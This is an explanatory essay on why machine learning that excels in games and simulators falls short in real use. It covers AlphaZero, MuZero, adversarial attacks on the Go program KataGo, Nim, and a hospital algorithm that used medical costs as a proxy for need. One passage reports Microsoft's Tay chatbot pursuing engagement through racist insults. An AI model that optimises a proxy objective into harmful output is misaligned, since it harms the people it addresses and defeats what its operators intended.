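# Why machine learning that succeeds in games and simulators can fail in the real world

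## Background: what a game gives a learner and the world does not

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill from examples or practice, without a person writing out each step. Some of the field's best-known successes came in games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours of training. Engineers have since applied methods from the same broad family to hospital records, robots and customer service, with much less consistent results. A system's performance in training or testing sometimes carries over to real use, which researchers call *transfer*, but sometimes most of it is lost.

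### Training as a search for a high score

Training is a search through possible ways of behaving for one that earns a high score. Caring for a houseplant is a small example. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including how wet the soil is, how much light reaches the leaves and whether the roots are healthy. An *action* is anything the owner can do, such as adding a cup of water or moving the pot to the window. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action, and it often involves chance. The *reward* is a number for how well things went, such as how many centimetres the plant grew this week. The *policy* is the rule the owner uses to choose an action based on what she observes, such as giving the plant a cup of water if the top of the soil feels dry.

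Reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning that works by trial and error, compresses the aim into one line. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) the goal is to choose the policy $\pi$ that makes the sum of expected rewards as large as possible:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the process. The best policy by this formula can be a bad one if $R$ is a poor measure of what people want. It can also be a bad one if the transitions in training differ from those in the world, because the average then weights outcomes by the wrong probabilities.

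The *objective* is the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. In reinforcement learning, it is the total reward. Other systems learn from examples paired with answers, called *labels*. For instance, a chest X-ray might be labeled with a diagnosis. The objective for these systems is usually a measure of error, which training reduces, and the "action" is the answer the system gives.

In the houseplant example, height is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the owner cares about, the plant's health. Height and health mostly go together, but many plants grow tall and thin when they lack light, so a policy that maximised height might well put the pot in a dim corner. The owner could also practise on a *simulator*, a program that imitates the world by computing the result of each action. A computer could simulate raising ten thousand plants overnight, but if the programmer had left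 out root rot, it could learn a policy of flooding the plants, which could kill real ones.

### Chess and the clinic

Chess supplies nearly everything the formula requires. The rules are complete, and DeepMind's team gave them to AlphaZero, which used them to compute the position after any sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* that giving a program a perfect model of its task already solves a great part of the problem.

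The state is visible too. Besides the pieces on the board, a player must know who may still castle, how often the position has occurred (a third time is a draw) and how many moves have passed without progress (fifty is a draw), all of which is in the record of the game. A learner can also repeat the game quickly, and losing does no harm. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. Each game ends with a result that both players accept, scored as minus one for a loss, zero for a draw and plus one for a win. Silver and colleagues stopped very long training games and counted them as draws, but the scoring required almost no other judgement calls.

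Unlike a learner in a game, a doctor treating a sixty-year-old man for high blood pressure has no rule book in which to look up what a given tablet will do in his body. She knows what it did on average in other people, and he may forget to take it. Conditions also change during treatment, as when he changes jobs or another doctor adds a drug. She cannot observe much of the state directly, and has to infer the condition of his arteries from a cuff reading, some blood tests and his own account of how he feels.

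The doctor cannot return the patient to Monday morning and try the other tablet, so she never finds out what it would have done, and a bad choice harms a person. Trials on many patients restore some of the repetition, but they average over people who differ. The treatment also has no natural end at which to judge it. She could reasonably judge it by three months of good readings, ten years without a stroke, or the length of the patient's life, and each could favour a different treatment.

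The patient and his doctor may also disagree about whether the result is good, since he may prefer a slightly higher reading to feeling dizzy every morning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that a health assistant's reward could be based on a combination of resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. These are all proxies for health. Beta blockers lower resting heart rate whether or not the patient gets fitter, and long sleep can be a symptom of illness.

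Silver and Sutton prefer such measurements because the usual alternative is for an expert to judge the advice before anyone has seen its consequences. A system trained on those judgements cannot discover a treatment better than the expert can recognise. They would also let the user's reports of satisfaction adjust how the measurements are combined, so the patient could correct a bad reward, which a fixed score does not allow. This does not remove the difficulty, because satisfaction is also a proxy, and people can have high blood pressure for years while feeling well.

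### Older statements of the contrast

The contrast is much older than AlphaZero. The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber gave it its best-known form in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973). They called the problems of social policy "wicked" and contrasted them with problems in chess and mathematics, where the solver can tell whether the problem has been solved. In a pluralistic society, they wrote, "there is nothing like the undisputable public good", and no objective definition of fairness either. A policy therefore cannot be correct or false as a proof can, and it makes no sense to talk of an optimal solution without severe qualifications. If they are right, more data will not remove this part of the difficulty. Even if a city knew exactly how a new motorway would affect every household, its residents could still disagree about whether to build it.

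Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, took up a similar contrast in the same year and drew the line far less sharply. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six features of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
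3. It can represent the moves that lead from one state to another.
4. It can represent any knowledge about the problem that it may acquire.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

Simon argued that chess is well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large". The best move exists in principle, but no machine can search far enough to find it, so a program has to choose moves using an approximate estimate of how good a position is. It must then think again when the opponent does something unexpected. The best programs played only modestly when Simon was writing, and they are far stronger now, but his point about approximation holds because AlphaZero also relies on an estimate of who is winning. The end of every chess game provides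 an easy and final check on that estimate, which a program in the clinic does not get.

Simon's other main example was an architect designing a house. She starts with no definite test of a good house and no list of everything she might consider. She makes progress by working on parts that do have a test, such as a heating system that must hold 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. Each part is well structured, and problems come from what the parts and the drawings leave out. Simon noted that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which Wright almost certainly did not intend.

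From such examples Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and fluid, and that the world hardly ever presents a well-structured problem. Problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". He added that artificial intelligence research usually studied the prepared problem and left the quality of the preparation to informal discussion. His remark also applies to a good deal of later machine learning, where a benchmark score measures performance on the prepared problem but gives little information about how well someone prepared it.

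He was still optimistic. A robot's internal picture of its surroundings will always be inexact, he argued, because it omits detail and because nobody can predict the effect of every action, but the robot can keep revising the picture as new information arrives. He thought this required no new kind of mechanism. He and Rittel and Webber differ on where the missing test of success would come from. Simon's architect can fill in the requirements as the work goes on because he has a client, but a public that disagrees with itself is not a client in that sense. Medicine includes both kinds of problem. One patient can often say what he wants, while a hospital deciding whom to treat first is much closer to the motorway case.

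Researchers drew the same contrast after AlphaZero. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that the program's ideas would generalise readily, because "games are a very, very unusual thing." Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, observed that results like AlphaZero's all came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. Her simulators modelled basic physics but not the details of touch, so a robot still needed real practice to screw on a bottle cap. Noam Brown, who had helped build a poker program that beat four professionals, thought the field was neglecting hidden information.

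Domingos's example of a badly chosen objective was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew in less than a day. Its objective was to engage people, and by his account racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that.

These remarks describe the field in 2018, when Quanta Magazine reported that the video game StarCraft II, in which players see only the parts of the map near their own forces, was beyond any AI. Silver and Sutton now list it, with poker and Stratego, among the games in which reinforcement learning has equalled or exceeded human performance. Programs could therefore overcome hidden information when they had exact rules and an exact score to practise with. Silver and Sutton also judge that the game-playing agents of that period never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language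 models came to handle a far wider range of tasks by training on huge collections of human writing instead.

### Two gaps and four choices

When a system does worse in use than in training, the world has changed, the score was wrong, or both. One can separate these causes in chess. Samothrakis and colleagues propose games in which the transitions, the rewards, and the available actions and observations may each change abruptly, and they imagine a rook that suddenly moves like a bishop. A program trained on ordinary chess would play worse in that game because its world had changed. If the rook moved as usual but the checkmated player now won, the same program would play its usual strong moves and lose because of the score.

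We can analyze a real failure the same way, by changing one ingredient at a time, first the world and then the score. In an invented example, a system learns in a simulator to choose blood-pressure treatments. Its score is the share of patients whose reading is below a target after three months. It scores 90% in the simulator and 75% with real patients. Doctors then find that 55% of the real patients are doing well in the sense originally intended, with lower blood pressure and no side effects that spoil their days.

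$$90 - 55 = \underbrace{(90 - 75)}_{\text{world gap: } 15} + \underbrace{(75 - 55)}_{\text{objective gap: } 20}$$

The *world gap* is the part of the loss that arises because the real situation differs from the training data or the simulator. The *objective gap* is the part that arises because the training score is not what people want. The two gaps need different repairs. A more faithful simulator addresses the 15-point world gap but does not directly address the 20-point objective gap. It could even widen the objective gap if the new policy became better at lowering readings in ways that patients dislike.

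The split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the doctors had changed the score first and found that only 60% of the simulated patients were doing well in the fuller sense. The score would then account for 30 of the same 35 points, and the world for 5. Changing the world first is usually more practical, because a simulator of blood pressure may have no variable for dizziness, and then nobody can compute the 60%. The 55% also depends on someone's judgement of what doing well means and how to measure it, so the objective gap is only as reliable as that judgement.

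Both gaps usually come from the preparation that Simon described, in which people make four kinds of choices. They choose the objective. They select the data, which determines whose X-rays or which years of weather a system learns from, and they clean it by throwing out whatever looks like an error or rubbish. Where practice in the world is too slow or too dangerous, they also design a simulator and decide what to leave out of it. A bad objective causes an objective gap, while the other three choices mostly cause a world gap. The nine cases follow these choices, beginning with board games, where the rules settle almost all of them in advance.

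## Go, chess and Nim: learning where the rules are exact

AlphaZero learns without human games. It stores what it learns in a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights that start at random values. A search uses the network to look ahead, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network's output better matches the search results.

### How AlphaZero learns

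For any position $s$ the network produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, gives each possible move a probability, which is a guess at how promising the move is. The second, $v$, estimates the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both outputs are arbitrary until the network is trained.

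Before each move the program runs a tree search made up of many simulations. In one simulation it follows a line of imagined moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, where the network supplies a fresh $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$. It then adds $v$ to a running average for every move along the line. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in training. At each step of the line, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest value of this sum, which Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, write as:

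$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has tried move A 90 times and move B 10 times. A has an average of 0.20 and a probability of 0.8, so it scores 0.20 plus a bonus of 0.09, or 0.29. B has an average of 0.15 and a probability of 0.2, so it scores 0.15 plus a bonus of 0.18, or 0.33, and the next simulation tries B despite its lower average. If the network had given B a probability of 0.001, B's bonus would have been less than 0.001 and the search would have tried A again.

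The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. AlphaZero draws its real move from this list, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with a result $z$ on the same scale as $v$. This is *self-play*. Training then changes the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

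The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network estimated 0.4 in a position and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the weights small (its $c$ is a different constant). Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so each round gives the network a slightly stronger player to copy.

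During the search, the exact rules determine each position considered and its legal moves. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the true result replaces the network's estimate. The rules also determine $z$, the result of the finished game. Only these true results ensure that the training loop learns from actual wins and losses. If the scoring were faulty, the network's estimates could match the search's perfectly and both could be wrong. In mathematics, a proof checker verifies proofs almost as reliably as the rules determine the result of a finished game.

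The method worked very well with exact results to learn from. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for each game but trained a separate network each time, so each network's skill was limited to its own game.

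### What MuZero removed and what it kept

Two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepMind's MuZero, which replaces the rules in its search with a learned model. One learned function turns the board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a proposed move, and computes the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third takes each hidden state and produces the familiar move probabilities and estimate of the result.

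The search then steps from one hidden state to the next without using the game's rules. A hidden state need not resemble a chessboard, because training requires only that the moves, results and rewards predicted over five steps match those from the search and from actual play.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set records for mean and median score across 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even when the search ran a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

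Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this as play without any knowledge of the game rules, but that is true only of the moves MuZero imagined. Every move it actually made went to a real game, which applied the rules, listed the legal moves in the current position and returned the reward. MuZero could also play an unlimited number of games. A version designed to learn from less experience still used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play. With a program like MuZero, the doctor treating the man with high blood pressure would not have to write down how each tablet acts on the body, but someone would still have to try a great many tablets on patients and decide how to score the results.

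### Beating a superhuman Go program

A program can also make serious mistakes when the rules and scoring are exact. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it, and count the area each controls at the end. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

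Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. They first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search as the attacker improved.

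The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It left some stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, an area containing enemy stones earns no points, whereas human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

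Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it learned a much more damaging strategy. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it at once. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unrepaired KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting they judge to be much stronger than the best human players. At ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

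Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the ring against several other leading Go programs.

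KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a new variant of the attack each time. The other used a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from each point's close neighbours, and Wu had suggested that it learned a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.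 The program won two of three games against professionals.

New attackers beat all three defences. These figures come from both teams and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work by the research institute FAR.AI:

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, ring positions added | 4,096 | 47% |
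| KataGo December 2023, more training on them | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more training on them | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. It also does not show some of the progress they made. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its training stalled. In the nine-round experiment, training against known attacks also took only one-eighteenth of the computing used to find them.

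Defences against one ring mostly failed against the next. A program that had trained on thousands of games against earlier variants still lost to new ones that look nearly the same to a person and are no harder for a person to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version.

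Because the transformer failed too, the researchers suspect that self-play itself is the cause. They inferred this by elimination, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or some other design might do better.

### Nim, where anyone can compute the best move

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so the attackers had to expose KataGo's mistakes by beating it. The matchstick game Nim allows a more direct test because its winning moves can be calculated exactly. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In a 2026 study in *Machine Learning*, Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps.

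With two equal heaps, the winning strategy is to copy the opponent's every move in the other heap. The exclusive-or rule extends this idea to any number of heaps. Write each heap in binary, as a sum of eights, fours, twos and ones, and count the 1s in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
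| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 5 (odd) |

A player wins by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. Here the eights, twos and ones columns are odd, so she must flip those three digits in a single heap. In the heap of 9, this changes 1001 to 0010, which is 2, so she takes seven counters. Flipping them in any other heap would make it larger, which the rules forbid, so this is the only winning move. Her opponent must then change exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and she can always make the columns even again. The empty board has only even columns, so she will take the last counter.

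The trained program gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of nine. That leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1, and the opponent can win by removing the heap of three. More than four million simulations did not correct the mistake, and only about nine of them tried the winning move. This is the weakness of the search formula, which gives a tiny bonus to a move with a tiny probability, so the search hardly ever tries it.

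Zhou and Riis measured how often the network could tell a winning position from a losing one. It was right about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. On the five-heap opening position, which came up in every game, it gave the correct move a probability of 97.9%. On the seven-heap opening, it found none of the three winning moves. Even so, the seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

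Here a *champion* is a player who gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, while an *expert* finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion needs only limited knowledge if he can always steer the game towards positions he knows.

### Why practice leaves gaps

Self-play trains a network only on the positions its players reach. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts the number of possible chess positions at around $10^{47}$. AlphaZero's 44 million training games, at 200 positions each, would contain fewer than $10^{10}$. The network has to generalise to the rest. In Go, if a network misjudges large rings of stones but neither side ever builds one, no lost game will correct the error. A high win rate against copies of itself doesn't reveal the error, because the copies share it.

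More varied starting positions are an obvious remedy, and KataGo already used some. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), standard self-play starts every game from the empty board, while KataGo starts some games after a few random moves or from slightly altered positions taken from earlier games. These starting positions probably stay close to ordinary play, which may be why they did not expose the ring.

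The ring attack used the same rules and scoring as KataGo's training, and only the positions were unfamiliar. KataGo's loss is therefore an example of a world gap, even though the simulator was perfect.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found the same effect in Chomp, a game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular grid and try to avoid the poisoned corner. After ordinary self-play on a 10-by-11 grid, the program chose the best move only 47% of the time. They then added an exact solver's answers to the training, which is possible only where such a solver exists. The new program made no mistakes in 60 complete games, but it found a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. In Connect Four, adding the solver's answers raised the share of best moves from 79% to 85%, but the program still made at least one mistake in each of 60 games.

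A shortage of positions cannot be the whole explanation, and in Nim it may not be the main one. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for every five-heap position. After the same self-play training, the table chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. The games had evidently contained enough information, but the network had failed to extract the rule from it. In a second test, each player could take only from their own heaps, so odd and even no longer mattered. The network then learned the best strategy within ten rounds.

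Rules that depend on whether a number is odd or even are unusually hard for neural networks because adding or removing one counter can reverse the answer. Someone can make a decent guess at who is ahead in Go from nine-tenths of the board, but hiding one heap in Nim may leave them with no information about who is winning.

Both tests used the five-heap board, which has only 3,840 positions, so they cannot show how much of the seven-heap failure comes from positions the program never encountered. The Nim program also ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move on eight processors, while DeepMind's AlphaZero had 5,000 specialised chips for generating games. With more computing power, the Nim program might well start to fail only on larger boards.

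### Strength in ordinary play

Despite these weaknesses, the programs still beat every human in ordinary play. Silver and colleagues set out to win games from the normal starting position, and they did. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them. The ring hardly matters to a player who wants a strong opponent or an analysis of a game. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), which announced the Nim study, stresses that the results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

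The reply holds as long as opponents play normally. Once the trick was public, a person could learn it and beat a program that no human could otherwise match. Gaps also sometimes appear without an attacker. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela missed the mate even after examining more than a million positions, although a traditional chess program would typically find such a mate almost at once.

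The exact rules did make these failures easy to find. Wang and colleagues could play thousands of games against a copy of KataGo without harming anyone, and they knew who had won each one.

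## Medical bills as a stand-in for medical need: choosing the objective

KataGo's developers could use the rules of Go to determine who had won each game. Hospitals have no such rules for identifying their neediest patients, so someone must choose a quantity to predict. One widely used American algorithm predicted medical bills accurately, but hospitals that relied on it passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the White patients they selected.

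### Who got extra help

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to rank patients by expected need. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest such algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination that outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Their main sample, from a large academic hospital between 2013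 and 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and the hospital used the prediction as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolment.

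### Comparing patients with equal scores

If the score measures need, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. For a measure of illness $H$ and a risk score $R$, this means

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

where the bar means "among patients with". Obermeyer and colleagues first counted each patient's active chronic conditions during the year that the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Judging by earlier long-term studies, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

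The researchers then simulated a programme without this disparity. They swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No working algorithm would reach that second figure, because the swaps relied on illness counts from the year being predicted, which a hospital would not have in advance. The swaps also replaced White patients only with Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off stayed out. The simulation still gives a rough idea of how many sicker Black patients the cut-off excluded.

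### Why accuracy did not reveal the fault

The same comparison for costs found almost no disparity. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 per Black patient and $4,995 per White patient. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs, the label it was trained on, would have approved it.

Two invented patients, Helen and Ruth, have the same diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Helen lives ten minutes from a clinic and can leave work for appointments. She sees two specialists and has a minor operation, and her bills for the year come to $9,000. Ruth is paid by the hour and lives two bus rides away. She skips the specialists and ends up in the emergency department once, and her bills come to $7,200. A perfect model would predict both amounts to the dollar. If nurses were assigned to patients with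 predicted bills above $8,000, Helen would get one and Ruth would not, although Ruth probably needs the help more.

Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep some patients from getting care, and that doctors' biases and patients' mistrust also matter. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

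The world gap here was small, because the cost predictions held up for real patients. Almost all of the loss came from the objective gap, the reverse of KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. Better cost predictions would not have closed that gap and could have widened it. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained a cost model on synthetic records that imitate the hospital's. At the 55th percentile, White patients cost somewhat more than Black patients with the same score, which a developer might try to fix. When the researchers added race as an input, the costs matched, but the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score grew.

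Government Technology reported that Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, responded that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but the hospitals were trying to identify medical need. Optum's better argument, reported in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, was that the conclusions were misleading because health systems use much more than cost to select patients.

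Obermeyer and colleagues tested that argument at their hospital, where doctors made many of the final decisions, and found that the doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

### Retraining on other labels

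The researchers then trained three models in the same way, again without race as an input, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in the third of the data that the researchers had kept out of training. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
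|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found expensive patients and sick patients reasonably well, and a developer could defend any of these labels. Yet the group selected by the model trained on chronic conditions had nearly twice the share of Black patients as the group selected by the cost model. The chronic-conditions model also found more illness but missed some high spenders.

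Optum repeated the original analysis on its national data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was a reasonable choice in some ways. Insurers already record it for every patient in a single unit, and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of ten leading algorithms, including this one. For a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients, cost would have been the right label. However, Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall spending.

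### How to test a proxy

The comparison works for other proxies too. The developer states the aim without mentioning the proxy, such as "find the patients who are most ill", and then collects several other measures of that aim, preferably ones that go wrong for different reasons. A count of diagnoses is only partly independent of medical bills, because a patient who never sees a doctor has few of either. Blood tests are somewhat better evidence, but there are no results for a patient if no one orders the tests.

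Next she compares people with the same score across groups for whom the proxy might work differently. For medical bills, these could include racial groups, rural patients and people without paid sick leave. She looks most carefully at people near the cut-off, because if a hospital enrols the top 3%, a high correlation between bills and need across all patients mostly reflects people who were never close to getting a place. She could apply the same check to a suite of software tests used as a proxy for good code, or to average error used as a proxy for a useful weather forecast.

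Bias checks can easily leave out independent measures of need. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes a care-management model at the University of California Davis's health system that predicts hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months. These outcomes probably reflect need better than total cost does. The team checked for bias by comparing predicted with actual visits across race, gender and neighbourhood. That check can find a group whose visits the model predicts badly, but not a group that stays away from hospital when ill, because a low prediction would match the low number of visits.

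### When every label is imperfect

Mhasawade and colleagues define an unbiased proxy more formally. Let $Y$ be a patient's true need, $Y'$ the proxy and $A$ the patient's group. For a proxy that is a consequence of need, as bills are, the condition is

$$Y' \perp A \mid Y$$

This condition means that among equally ill people, the proxy does not depend on group. Bills fail it because equally ill Black and White patients have different bills on average. But nobody observes $Y$ directly, so the method needs at least one unbiased proxy to detect a biased one, and we cannot tell from the data alone which proxy is unbiased.

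Mhasawade and colleagues treat the count of chronic conditions as the unbiased measure. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their conditions probably go unrecorded, so the count may be biased in the same direction as the bills. Here the true disparity would be larger than the measured one, and the original finding would still hold. In other cases, two proxies with the same bias could match, and comparing them would not reveal the problem at all.

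One response is to look for evidence against a model. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) compares a model's predictions with several acceptable proxies and with one outcome the model should not predict. If a score meant to measure illness predicted who can easily get time off work better than it predicted the proxies for illness, the hospital would have reason to distrust it. Passing the test does not show that the score measures illness.

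Developers can also change the inputs when they cannot get a better label. Ruth's postcode might help a model predict her bills only because it reveals how far she lives from a clinic. Without it, the model would rely more on her diagnoses, so it would predict bills less accurately but might predict illness better. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing selected inputs improved predictions of the true outcome, and proposes building the inputs from criteria that experts write. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), biased labels did more harm in datasets whose other inputs strongly revealed which group a person belonged to.

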